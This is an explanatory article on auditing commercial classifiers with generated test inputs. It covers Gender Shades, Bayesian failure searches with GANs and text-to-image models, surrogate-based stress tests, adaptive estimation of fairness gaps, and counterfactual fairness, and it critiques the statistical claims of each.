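# Auditing deployed classifiers with generated inputs, and third-party benchmarking of commercial AI

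## Why auditors generate their own test inputs

A deployed classifier is a machine-learning model in use that assigns inputs to categories or scores them. Some classifiers estimate age and gender from a photograph of a face, while others flag abusive posts or rank job applicants by their CVs. The companies that sell these products rarely let outsiders look inside them, so independent auditors mostly test them by submitting inputs with known answers and studying the outputs. Auditors long relied on collected inputs, such as photographs of real people. By 2019, researchers were also making test inputs with generative models, which produce images or text. This gives auditors far more control over the test inputs but also introduces new sources of error.

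### What an outsider can see

Commercial classifiers usually answer through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send inputs to a product and receive its answers. OpenAI's documentation page *Moderation* shows how this works for the company's free content filter. A developer's program sends a text or an image and names the model that should classify it. The filter returns a structured file with one overall flag, a true-or-false verdict for each of 13 categories such as harassment or violence, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the filter marks as true, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it marks as false.

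An auditor has to read such documentation closely. The filter covers hate speech in text only, and it returns a score of 0 for that category when an image arrives without text. Someone testing it on hateful images without text would get zeros because the filter had not checked them for hate speech. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the interface, so an audit describes the filter as it was at the time of the test.

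Face analysers work in much the same way. A reply from Amazon's Rekognition can contain an estimated age range, a predicted gender and the emotions a face appears to express, according to AWS's *FaceDetail* reference page. Rekognition predicts gender from appearance alone. AWS warns that it might classify a male actor in a long-haired wig as female, and advises against using the prediction for decisions that affect a person's rights or access to services.

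An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights, code or training data. This is enough to compute an error rate and compare it between groups, provided the auditor knows the right answers. Some comparisons do not need right answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses the demographic parity gap, which is p₁ − p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of two groups that receive the favourable result. The product fails the audit when the size of the gap exceeds a tolerance ε. A hiring filter that passes 40% of men and 30% of women has a gap of ten percentage points, whether or not it picked good candidates.

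### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the model for many later audits, tested whether three commercial gender classifiers worked equally well for women and men with lighter and darker skin. Existing test sets were of little help. Only 22 of the 500 public figures (4.4%) in IJB-A, a US government set, were darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three annotators labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", because a skin type judged from a photograph can easily be off by one step. They took gender from names, titles and appearance. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits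 through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

| Product in 2017 | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A customer who saw only the "All" column would conclude that the products were right about nine times in ten. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits and at least 61% of each product's errors. (The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally describe the faces a product *labels* female. The published figures only add up if the rate is the share of each group's faces that got the wrong label, and that is how to read the table.)

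These numbers are out of date. Raji and Buolamwini retested the products in 2019 and found that the companies had improved their models after publication. IBM left the face recognition business in June 2020, according to Axios (*IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). Microsoft closed gender prediction to new customers in June 2022 and gave existing ones a year to stop using it (*Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*). Face++'s product page, *Face Attributes*, still lists gender. The study's design has lasted: auditors label a balanced set of real faces, send the same set to every product, and break the errors down by combinations of attributes.

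### Where collected data runs out

Gender Shades is an observational audit, meaning that the auditor uses collected examples and does not control their attributes. Groups in such an audit shrink quickly as the question gets narrower. Buolamwini and Gebru worried that the African portraits might be worse photographs, so they repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where image quality was comparable to Europe's. They found the same pattern, with error rates for darker-skinned women between 23.8% and 36.0%. But the South African subset contained only about 27 lighter-skinned women. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on them, but a product that misclassified one such woman in ten would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score on 27 faces.

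Attributes are also correlated with one another. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that few of the male parliamentarians have long hair and almost none of the lighter-skinned women have short hair, so hair length could account for part of what looks like an effect of skin. Buolamwini and Gebru had similarly suggested that darker skin might go along with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were scarce in the training data. The products did fail on the darker-skinned women's portraits, but these correlations leave an engineer unsure what to fix. In an experimental audit, the auditor instead sets the attributes of the inputs and measures the effect on the output.

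Developers have scraped photographs of faces from the web on a large scale without permission. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) report in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that prominent datasets have been altered or retracted because of the resulting disputes over privacy and intellectual property. In response, they built a dataset at Sony AI of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people who consented and were paid.

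*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes a collection that began in April 2023 and was released in 2025. Sony considered ten data vendors and hired four, and 296 annotators and 184 quality checkers worked on the images. Residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part. Sony aimed for an even spread over 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but older people were under-represented, and even a perfect spread would have put only about 40 people in each group. Any collected set is unlikely to include enough dark-skinned women over seventy who wear glasses for an auditor to test whether a face analyser misjudges their age.

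### How the generators work

The generator is the model that makes the test inputs, and it is separate from the classifier under audit. Auditors use three main kinds.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the other learns to tell those images from real photographs. Each improves in response to the other until the generated images look much like photographs. The auditor then keeps only the image-making network. Each list of numbers it can take is a point in its latent space. Neighbouring points yield similar images, and a step in a particular direction may lengthen the hair or darken the skin while leaving much of the face unchanged. Balakrishnan and colleagues found such directions by asking people to rate randomly generated faces and fitting a linear model that predicts the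 ratings from the numbers. McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, instead trained a GAN on labelled photographs, so that they could specify race and gender directly and let 100 random numbers determine the rest of the face.

To train a diffusion model, the developer adds random speckle to photographs in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the network starts with pure speckle and removes it step by step, with a written description guiding each step. Using these models now takes hardly any expertise. *Evidence-based Decision Modeling for Synthetic Face Detection with Uncertainty-driven Active Learning* (2026) notes that ordinary users can generate high-quality images with commercial services such as Midjourney and Flux, and that people can barely tell these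 images from real ones. But a written description gives the auditor only loose control, since a request for "a nurse" may also determine the person's gender and clothing even if the auditor specified neither.

Auditors use language models to generate text inputs. A model can draft several hundred CVs with the same work history, or rewrite one threat in slang, in formal prose and with spelling mistakes. Here too, the auditor gives the model instructions and has to check that it followed them.

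Audits that use generated inputs still depend on collected data, because the generators are trained on it. McDuff and colleagues trained theirs on 20,000 photographs from a large celebrity dataset. According to their table, those photographs show 1,367 people, only slightly more than the number of parliamentarians in Gender Shades. Balakrishnan and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a public GAN that tended to produce Caucasian-looking faces because its training photographs were skewed towards them, so they had to steer it towards other faces. Generated faces also leave the question of consent open, because the training photographs show real people.

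### From question to claim

An audit with generated inputs moves from a question to a generator, a set of checked inputs, the queries, an estimate and finally a claim. McDuff and colleagues, who were all at Microsoft, followed these steps to test whether face products from IBM and a smaller company, SightEngine, served some groups worse than others. They generated faces with their GAN and checked it by having five crowd workers judge 400 samples. For seven of these, most of the workers saw a different gender from the one requested. The researchers then sent generated faces to both APIs, counted how often each product missed a face or gave the wrong gender, and claimed to have found systematic bias in both.

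*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) puts the middle of the chain into one formula. Let r be a random seed, G the generator, M the classifier under audit, and φ a scoring rule that gives 1 when the reply has the property of interest (for instance, when it is wrong) and 0 when it does not. The audit then estimates

average over r of φ(G(r), M(G(r))).

The average covers only the inputs G produces. If G makes well-lit portraits, the estimate is an error rate on those portraits. Applying it to customers' photographs requires a further argument that the photographs are like the portraits.

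How the auditor should choose the seeds depends on the question. Three are common, and they call for different designs.

An auditor may generate inputs to find where a classifier fails. The auditor can use each reply to choose the next input, and a single confirmed failure counts as a finding. The share of failures among the inputs tried is a poor estimate of how often the classifier fails overall, because the auditor was looking for failures.

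Measuring how often a classifier fails requires many inputs drawn at random from a stated population. Estimating an error rate of around 10% to within two percentage points takes roughly 860 inputs for each group, and halving that margin takes four times as many. Generated inputs are cheap enough to make such numbers realistic, although the queries and the checking still cost money.

To test whether one attribute changes a classifier's answer, the auditor needs pairs of inputs, each made up of an original and a counterfactual, which is a copy with that attribute changed and the rest meant to stay fixed. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, illustrates the idea with an experiment on people. Moss-Racusin and colleagues sent science faculty applications for a laboratory manager's job that were identical except for the name,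 John or Jennifer. The faculty favoured John, and only the name could explain the difference. A large effect in such pairs does not show how often the classifier goes wrong in ordinary use.

Confusing where a model misbehaves with how often it does so produces bad claims, and automated auditors make this mistake easy. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model probed medical risk models, some of which contained flaws that the researchers had planted. It found the models that underestimated risk for a subgroup of patients, an important kind of flaw, in 24 of 24 runs. But it also reported 1,132 problems, and listed more of them for clean models (17.3 per run on average) than for flawed ones (10.0). Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed. The check measured how the model behaved on average,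 while most of the reports described what it did at one cut-off point or for one profile of patient. Many reports correctly described where a behavior occurred but were of little use for judging how often it occurred. Among the failed reports, only 12% described something that the model did for at least 5% of the patients in its training data.

### Audits and benchmarks

An audit in the narrow sense examines one product and can tailor its inputs to that product's weak points. A benchmark compares many products or models, so it has to give them all the same test. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026), for example, tests 24 face recognition models on seven real and 12 synthetic datasets. Gender Shades combines elements of both. It tested a specific suspicion about three commercial products, but it gave them all the same portraits, so their error rates can also be compared.

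Auditors can use generated inputs either to compare products or to find their failures, if they decide early which they want to do. A fixed set of generated faces works as a benchmark as long as developers do not train on it. Adapting the inputs to each product's failures reveals more of them, but each product then gets a different test, so the resulting error rates cannot be used to rank the products.

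## Searching for a classifier's failures with few queries

Random test inputs are an inefficient way to find the mistakes of a good classifier. If a face analyser gets 2% of faces wrong, 400 random faces will turn up about eight mistakes, too few to show what the misjudged faces have in common. An auditor who generates inputs can search more efficiently by using the classifier's earlier outputs to decide what to generate next. McDuff and colleagues built an early search of this kind for their 2019 audit of classifiers from IBM and SightEngine. Later researchers have used the idea with text-to-image generators and to estimate gaps between groups.

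### A search loop around a face generator

To train their generator, McDuff and colleagues needed photographs labelled by race and gender. Their celebrity dataset had no labels for race, so they used each person's nationality, taken from online biographies, as a stand-in. To reduce labelling errors, they took people only from countries with fairly homogeneous populations. The faces labelled Black came from Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa; those labelled South Asian came from India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka; those labelled Northeast Asian came from Japan, China, South Korea and Hong Kong; and those labelled White came from Australia. Each group had 5,000 images, half of men and half of women.

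The rule is least reliable for South Africa, which supplied 1,984 of the 2,500 images of "Black" women. The country has a sizeable white minority, so nationality cannot distinguish its black celebrities from its white ones.

The GAN takes random numbers and an input θ that sets the race and gender of the face. θ is a list of eight numbers, one for each combination of race and gender, such as "South Asian men", with a 1 for the chosen combination and 0 for the others. During training, the network that evaluated the images was also trained to sort them into the eight groups, which pushed the image-generating network to produce faces that matched θ. Training started with 4×4-pixel images and repeatedly doubled the resolution up to 128×128.

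The audit then runs in a loop:

1. The search picks a value of θ, and the generator turns it into a face, f(θ).
2. The auditor's program sends the face to the API, which returns the location of any face it detects and a predicted gender.
3. The program records a loss, L_c, which is 1 if the API made a mistake and 0 if it did not.
4. The search uses the results so far to pick the next θ.

A search that only chased mistakes would keep going back to the first weak spot it found. McDuff and colleagues therefore had it look for the θ that maximises

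L = (1 − α)·L_c + α·min‖Θ_i − θ‖.

The Θ_i are settings that the search has already found, of which the researchers kept 50. ‖Θ_i − θ‖ is the straight-line distance between an old setting and the new one, and "min" selects the smallest of these distances, so the term is large when the new setting is unlike any found before. The weight α, between 0 and 1, determines how much this novelty counts compared with causing an error. With α = 0.6, a misclassified face at a distance of 0.5 from its nearest predecessor scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. A correctly classified face at a distance of 1.2 scores slightly higher, at 0.72.

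L_c for a face is available only after a paid query. Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding high scores in few attempts when each evaluation is expensive. It fits a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. For every untried setting, the model gives a predicted score and a measure of the prediction's uncertainty, assuming that nearby settings have similar scores. The program then picks the setting with the highest "expected improvement", which is the average amount by which the setting would beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero. A setting can rank highly because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain. After each reply, the program refits the model and picks again.

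In the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published for the paper, one reviewer called the search "most likely an overkill" for a setting with only eight possible values. The criticism is reasonable, because with 400 queries an auditor could generate 50 faces for each of the eight groups and compare the error rates. The novelty term also suits this setting poorly. The search moves through a continuous eight-dimensional space, and the program converts each point to the group whose coordinate is largest. Two distant points can therefore stand for the same group, so the novelty term can reward a move that changes nothing the search controls about the face.

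The same reviewer asked why the researchers needed a GAN, since the search could have picked labelled photographs from their dataset. McDuff and colleagues responded by running the search on the training photographs as well. It found gender errors at a 16% higher rate with generated faces, partly because it ran out of photographs in the regions where the API failed most.

### The results for IBM and SightEngine

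The table gives the error rates that McDuff and colleagues found, in per cent, with 400 images in each trial.

| Product and task (2019) | All | Black | South Asian | NE Asian | White | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, face detection | 8.05 | 16.9 | 7.63 | 3.96 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 2.27 |
| IBM, gender | 8.26 | 9.00 | 2.13 | 20.0 | 1.87 | 15.8 | 0.27 |
| SightEngine, face detection | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
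| SightEngine, gender | 2.84 | 3.39 | 0.74 | 5.85 | 1.38 | 5.14 | 0.00 |

McDuff and colleagues conclude that both APIs failed at significantly higher rates on African and South Asian faces. Their table supports this for IBM's face detector, which missed Black faces more than four times as often as White ones and South Asian faces twice as often, but it does not support the claim for both APIs. SightEngine missed no Black or South Asian faces. Its only misses were among Northeast Asian faces, and they may be a single image, since one face in 189 is 0.53%. SightEngine also made fewer gender errors on South Asian faces than on White ones, and IBM's gender errors on these two groups were about equally rare. The claim and the table appear in both the May 2019 preprint and the published NeurIPS version.

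In gender classification, by contrast, nearly all the errors were men whom the products classified as women, and both companies' products did worst on Northeast Asian faces. McDuff and colleagues suggest that a fringe, make-up or a lack of facial hair may have contributed. They did not test this, and could not have with their generator, which controlled only race and gender.

McDuff and colleagues do not state outright whether the images behind this table came from random sampling or from the adaptive search. They write that they ran "our sampling procedure", a phrase they use elsewhere for the Bayesian search. In every row, the figure for all faces is almost exactly the plain average of the four racial groups, as it would be if each group had supplied a quarter of the images, which fits random sampling. But the gender figures do not fit it. The overall figure of 8.05% in the first row implies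 that about 64% of the faces were men, while random sampling would have produced about half. A search that was drawn towards errors would have generated such a surplus of men.

If the search did supply the images, the error rate within each of the eight groups would still be roughly right, however many faces came from that group, because the search chose only the group and left the rest of the face to chance. But the table merges groups, which hides those rates. IBM got the gender of 20% of Northeast Asian faces wrong, and nearly all the misclassified faces must have been men. IBM's error rate for Northeast Asian men was therefore about 40% if half the Northeast Asian faces were men, but about 27% if three quarters were. A table with one column for each of the eight groups would have shown the actual rate.

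The mix of men and women does not seem to explain IBM's 16.9% detection error on Black faces. If race made no difference, even an all-male group should have had an error of about 11.3%. All of these figures are for 2019 products, and IBM left the market a year later.

McDuff and colleagues also compared the search with random sampling on IBM's API, using 400 images for each. The search found almost 50% more failures, and it did best with α = 0.6. However, the caption of the graph comparing the two methods gives α = 1 for the search. At that value the formula gives errors no weight and rewards only novelty. The caption may be a mistake, or the researchers may have plotted a different weighting from the one they wrote down, so it is unclear which setting produced the increase.

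The researchers used the failures to improve a gender classifier they had trained on a racially unbalanced set of 14,000 photographs. Adding 800 generated faces from the search to its training data raised its accuracy from 81% to 87%, compared with 92% for a classifier trained on a balanced set.

### Why a count of failures is not an error rate

Suppose an API gets 8% of faces wrong. An auditor who sends it 400 random faces can expect about 32 errors. A search that finds 50% more errors with the same number of queries will find 48, or 12% of the faces sent. This overstates the API's error rate because the search sends it more of the faces that it gets wrong. The overstatement grows as the search improves, and a search that found only failures would suggest an error rate of 100%.

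The simplest remedy is to draw a separate random sample. With 400 random faces, an auditor can estimate an error rate of 8% to within about 2.7 percentage points. If the auditor submits the random faces first, the search can start from the classifier's replies, so those queries serve both purposes. The auditor then reports the error rate from the random sample and treats the search results as examples of failures.

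Reweighting can also correct the biased count. Suppose the faces come in equal numbers from two groups, and the API misclassifies 16% of one group and none of the other, for an overall error rate of 8%. A search sends 300 faces from the hard group and 100 from the easy one, and finds 48 errors. The hard group makes up three quarters of the queries when it should make up half, so each of its faces gets a weight of ½ ÷ ¾ = ⅔. Each face from the easy group gets a weight of ½ ÷ ¼ = 2. The 48 errors then count as 32 out of 400, which is 8% again.

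*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) gives the general rule for a fixed pool of examples, which is to weight each one by the inverse of its probability of selection. In 1,000 simulated trials reported in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), the unweighted error estimate from actively chosen examples was biased, while the weighted estimates had about zero bias.

Reweighting requires every input to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. *Active Testing* (2021) meets this condition by choosing test examples at random with unequal probabilities. A search based on expected improvement does not, because it always takes the top candidate and leaves the others with no chance. An auditor who wants to find failures and estimate an error rate from the same queries has to add randomness from the start. For example, the program could pick one of the eight groups at random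 in one query out of five, instead of following the search.

That version is usable but noisy. An error in a group that the search would have passed over gets a weight of 5, while an error in the search's preferred group gets a weight of about 0.15, so a few draws from the neglected groups can dominate the estimate. According to *Active Testing*, selection probabilities suited to the question can make the estimate much less noisy than one from random sampling. But a search designed to find failures will not necessarily have such probabilities, and for most audits a separate random sample is easier to carry out and defend.

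### Searching through written descriptions

McDuff and colleagues expected their search to be more useful as the number of attributes grew. Text-to-image generators make this easy to test, because an auditor can add an attribute by adding a few words to a description. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) searched for the conditions under which an image classifier fails to recognise a dog. The classifier was right on more than 99% of the standard test photographs.

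The researchers described each image by weather, location, time of day, the dog's colour and the viewpoint. Removing impossible combinations, such as sunshine at night, left 1,032. They turned each combination into a one-sentence description, such as one of a brown dog seen from the side in a sunny city, and used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to generate images from it. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare each image with all 1,032 sentences, and kept the image only if its own sentence was the best match. They wanted 50 valid images for each combination and sometimes had to generate hundreds to get them. The whole set took about 200 hours on one graphics processor.

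After testing every combination, they replayed different searches on the stored results to see how quickly each found the worst cases. Bayesian optimisation found all of the worst 10% after testing about 40% of the combinations. A random search would on average have found only 40% of them by then. A common software-testing method, which picks a small set of combinations so that every pair or triple of attribute values occurs at least once, did hardly better than random selection.

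The search worked with a simple predictor, a linear model that adds up a contribution from each attribute. This suggests that the classifier's difficulties mostly add up too, so that a blue dog is hard, fog is hard, and a blue dog in fog is harder still. Le Coz and colleagues warn that the search may never reach a combination that is much harder than its separate attributes would suggest. Failures may therefore remain even when the search stops finding them.

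Each step of this search measures a combination's accuracy on 50 images, whereas McDuff and colleagues got a single right or wrong answer per step. That accuracy is a fair estimate for the combination's images that passed the filter, but the auditor reintroduces some bias by picking out the worst results. With 50 images, a combination with a true accuracy of 90% can easily score between 82% and 98%, and the auditor ends up reporting those that happen to score low. An auditor should test the worst combinations again on new images before publishing their accuracies.

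Some of the failures may also be caused by the generator. Nearly all the images of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night were cartoons, but the effect disappeared when the researchers changed "raining" to "snowing". A classifier that misses the dogs in the rainy images may therefore be failing because of the cartoon style rather than the rain.

### Stress tests built without the target's replies

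Le Coz and colleagues had to list the attributes in advance. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to choose what to vary. First, a captioning model describes a real test photograph. The language model then changes one aspect of the caption, which may be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture. A filter discards changes that affect the object the classifier is supposed to recognise. An image-editing method based on Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to fit the new caption while keeping the rest as it was.

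Prabhu and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, using 15 categories in which classifiers are known to rely on the surroundings. One classifier recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but failed when the program turned the huskies into schnauzers, presumably because schnauzers seldom pull sleds in the training photographs. Across four classifiers, accuracy fell by between 4.2 and 8.0 percentage points. To check whether the editing process itself caused the drop, the researchers also ran the photographs through the generator without changing the captions. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the original.

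This control does not cover edits that accidentally remove the object. Fifteen people judged a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible 95% of the time. If the other 5% no longer show the object, even a perfect classifier could lose up to five points of accuracy. The smallest drop in the study was no larger than that, so it is weak evidence of a real flaw in that classifier. The drops of six to eight points are stronger evidence, though bad labels could still account for much of them.

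LANCE does not use the classifier's replies to choose its edits. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, added a search, but they ran it against a surrogate, a stand-in model on their own computers. The name refers to images that are noticeably different from ordinary test photographs without being wholly unlike them. The method works in rounds:

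1. A language model (OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna) writes ten variations of a simple caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". Each one adds another object, changes the dragonfly's appearance or changes the setting.
2. A filter removes captions with a high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. This is meant to weed out nonsense.
3. An image generator makes one picture for each remaining caption, and an object detector discards pictures in which it cannot find the dragonfly.
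4. The surrogate classifies the remaining pictures, and the program keeps the one on which it does worst. The caption of that picture is the starting point for the next round.

After three rounds, the dragonfly is in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets and perched on a porcelain teacup.

Although the search had used only ResNet-50, an old and fairly weak classifier, the pictures also fooled stronger ones. Accuracy fell by about 45% across several image collections, and by about 23% for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In tests with four ImageNet classifiers, average accuracy was around 75% after one round, just under 50% after two and between 24% and 32% after three. On the categories the two sets share, the classifiers got 23% of the third-round pictures right, compared with 27% of those in ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that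 people had selected because classifiers got them wrong.

An auditor can run the whole search on a surrogate and query the commercial product only once for each finished picture. This works to the extent that models share weaknesses, and Sivakumar and colleagues found that they do. When they repeated the search with six different surrogates, all six tended to pick pictures with a hot-air balloon as the hardest. Three other models, not used in the search, scored 11.9 points lower on those pictures than on other versions of the same image. But all the classifiers in these tests were public research models, so the size of the effect on commercial products is unknown. A surrogate also cannot reveal a weakness that only the audited product has.

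The accuracy drops should be discounted further because the object detector passed some pictures with wrong labels. Sivakumar and colleagues showed that generated pictures are not difficult in themselves, since accuracy fell by no more than 1% on plain ones without added elements. But when they had people check 699 pictures, they found that the detector had passed 79 in which people could not see the labelled object. It passed at most 600 pictures in total, so at least 13% of those it passed had a wrong label.

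The search probably makes this worse. The program keeps whichever picture gets the worst score from the surrogate, and a picture labeled "dragonfly" that shows a teacup but no dragonfly will score very poorly. Pictures with wrong labels may therefore be more common in the finished test set than among all the pictures that passed the detector. Bad labels on 13% of the pictures could not alone explain a fall from 75% to below a third, but the true share in the final set could be higher, so an auditor would need people to check the selected pictures before accusing a company of anything. Even with perfect labels, the drop would describe performance on pictures chosen for their difficulty, and few customers take pictures like these.

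### Using adaptive queries to estimate a gap

An auditor can also use adaptive queries for measurement, provided the search looks for informative inputs instead of failures. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) does this to measure differences in how well a classifier serves two groups. It uses the AUC, which for a moderation filter is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper's measure, ΔAUC, is the difference between the AUC for comments about one group and the AUC for comments about the other.

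BAFA needs a pool of comments with known labels. It first queries a small set that covers both groups, then trains small language models as surrogates that match the filter's scores on those comments to within a set tolerance. Many different surrogates can do this, but their scores differ on comments not yet queried. BAFA looks for the surrogates with the largest and smallest ΔAUC, and the true gap should lie between these two values. It then queries the comments on which the two surrogates' scores differ most, because the filter's replies will rule out at least one of them. The interval shrinks with each batch until it is narrow enough, and its midpoint is the estimate.

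The estimate comes from the surrogates, which avoids the bias of counting failures among hand-picked inputs. But its accuracy depends on how well the surrogates imitate the product. In the simulations in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, an estimator that relied on a surrogate in a similar way had a persistent error.

The researchers compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws comments at random from each group. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a target.

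| Audited model | Target error in ΔAUC | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech filter with a planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech filter with a planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from the easiest case. Hartmann and colleagues built that filter themselves and flipped labels in its training data to create a large gap of about 0.14. The stratified sampling figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. Even the low end is several times what BAFA needed, so there is little doubt that BAFA saves queries here.

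The test on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, is closer to a real audit. BAFA cut the number of queries needed there about fivefold at the stricter error target of 0.02, but the intervals are wide enough that the true reduction could be much smaller. For the first 100 to 120 queries, BAFA did worse than simple sampling. The gap between men and women was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate with an error of 0.05 could not show which group the model served better, and the last row of the table is of little practical interest. With an error of 0.02, an auditor could detect the larger gaps but not the smaller ones.

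A real auditor would also find it harder to know when to stop. The researchers knew the true gap, so they could count queries until the error fell below the target. An auditor could judge only by the width of BAFA's interval. That interval contained the true value more than 95% of the time for the hate speech filter, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, because the small surrogates were a poor match for a much larger model. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the interval as a guarantee in such cases.

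Both tests used existing collections of real text. A generator could supply the pool instead, which would help with groups that are rare in collected data, but the audit would then measure the gap on generated text, and its accuracy would depend on the labels. BAFA uses fewer queries but more computation, because it retrains its surrogates after every batch. Hartmann and colleagues concede that the extra computation conflicts with their aim of helping auditors who have few resources. BAFA makes most sense when queries are expensive or the provider limits their number.

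## Changing one attribute at a time

Searching and sampling show where a classifier does badly, but not which feature of the input is responsible. To identify that feature, auditors use counterfactual inputs, such as a photograph edited to make a face look more masculine or feminine. Researchers have done this with single faces, grids of matched faces and pairs of faces. Some of their results seem to contradict audits based on collected photographs.

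### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the idea a formal definition. They call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person and every possible answer y,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual value, and a′ is any other value. X is everything else known about the person, and Ŷ is the prediction. The left side is the probability of prediction y for the person as they are, and the right side is the probability of the same prediction had the attribute been different. To calculate the right side, one infers the person's hidden background factors from what is known, sets A to a′, and recalculates everything that depends on A.

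Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars is unfair under the definition, even if its pricing formula leaves out race, because changing a customer's race would change the likely colour of the car and so the price.

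To compute error rates by group, an auditor needs the correct answers and compares different people, such as the men and women in a set of portraits. Counterfactual fairness compares each person with an altered version of the same person and doesn't require correct answers. A product that labels every photograph "nurse" is perfectly fair by this definition, because no edit changes its output.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness amounts to giving each group the same share of each answer. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that equal shares do not show how individuals are treated. Silva, who helped write the original definition, seems right. A firm can invite 30% of its female applicants and 30% of its male applicants to interview even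 if many of the women would have received a different answer as men, provided that as many would have gained an invitation as lost one.

In the insurance example, a change of race also affects the car, but people who apply the definition to photographs usually take a shortcut and try to hold everything else constant. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, object that this shortcut ignores the causal links between attributes. If an edit makes a face older, for example, the hair should probably turn grey too. Their generator adjusts such dependent attributes, but somebody must first specify which attributes depend on which. Most audits skip this step, so they measure how a classifier responds to a visible cue rather than everything that would follow from belonging to another group.

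### From smiles to job titles

An early attempt came from Google. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, tested a smile detector that they had trained themselves on photographs of celebrities. They found directions in a GAN's latent space that corresponded to attributes such as make-up or youth. They then measured

S = average over z of [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))],

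where z is the code of a face, G is the generator, d is a step in the direction of the attribute, and f is the detector's smile score between 0 and 1. Since make-up has no bearing on whether someone is smiling, S should be close to zero for make-up. The detector turned out to be sensitive to several such attributes, most of all for faces it was already unsure about. Because S is an average, it can also be zero when as many faces gain a smile as lose one, so Denton and colleagues counted the changes in each direction separately.

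They chose not to edit gender. The labels in their data allowed only "male" or "not male", and the celebrities showed a narrow range of ways to look like either, so an edit would mostly have reproduced a stereotype. They also found that editing one attribute could change others. Adding make-up sometimes changed the hair or removed a beard, so a detector that reacted to the beard would have appeared to react to the make-up.

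Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, edited both gender and race in photographs of faces, and they tested commercial products. They used a fader network, a type of encoder-decoder. The encoder compresses a photograph into a code, and the decoder rebuilds the photograph from the code and a separate number, *a*, that represents gender. During training, another network is trained to predict gender from the code, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. This removes information about gender from the code, so the decoder has to rely on *a*. Changing *a* then redraws the same face as more masculine or more feminine.

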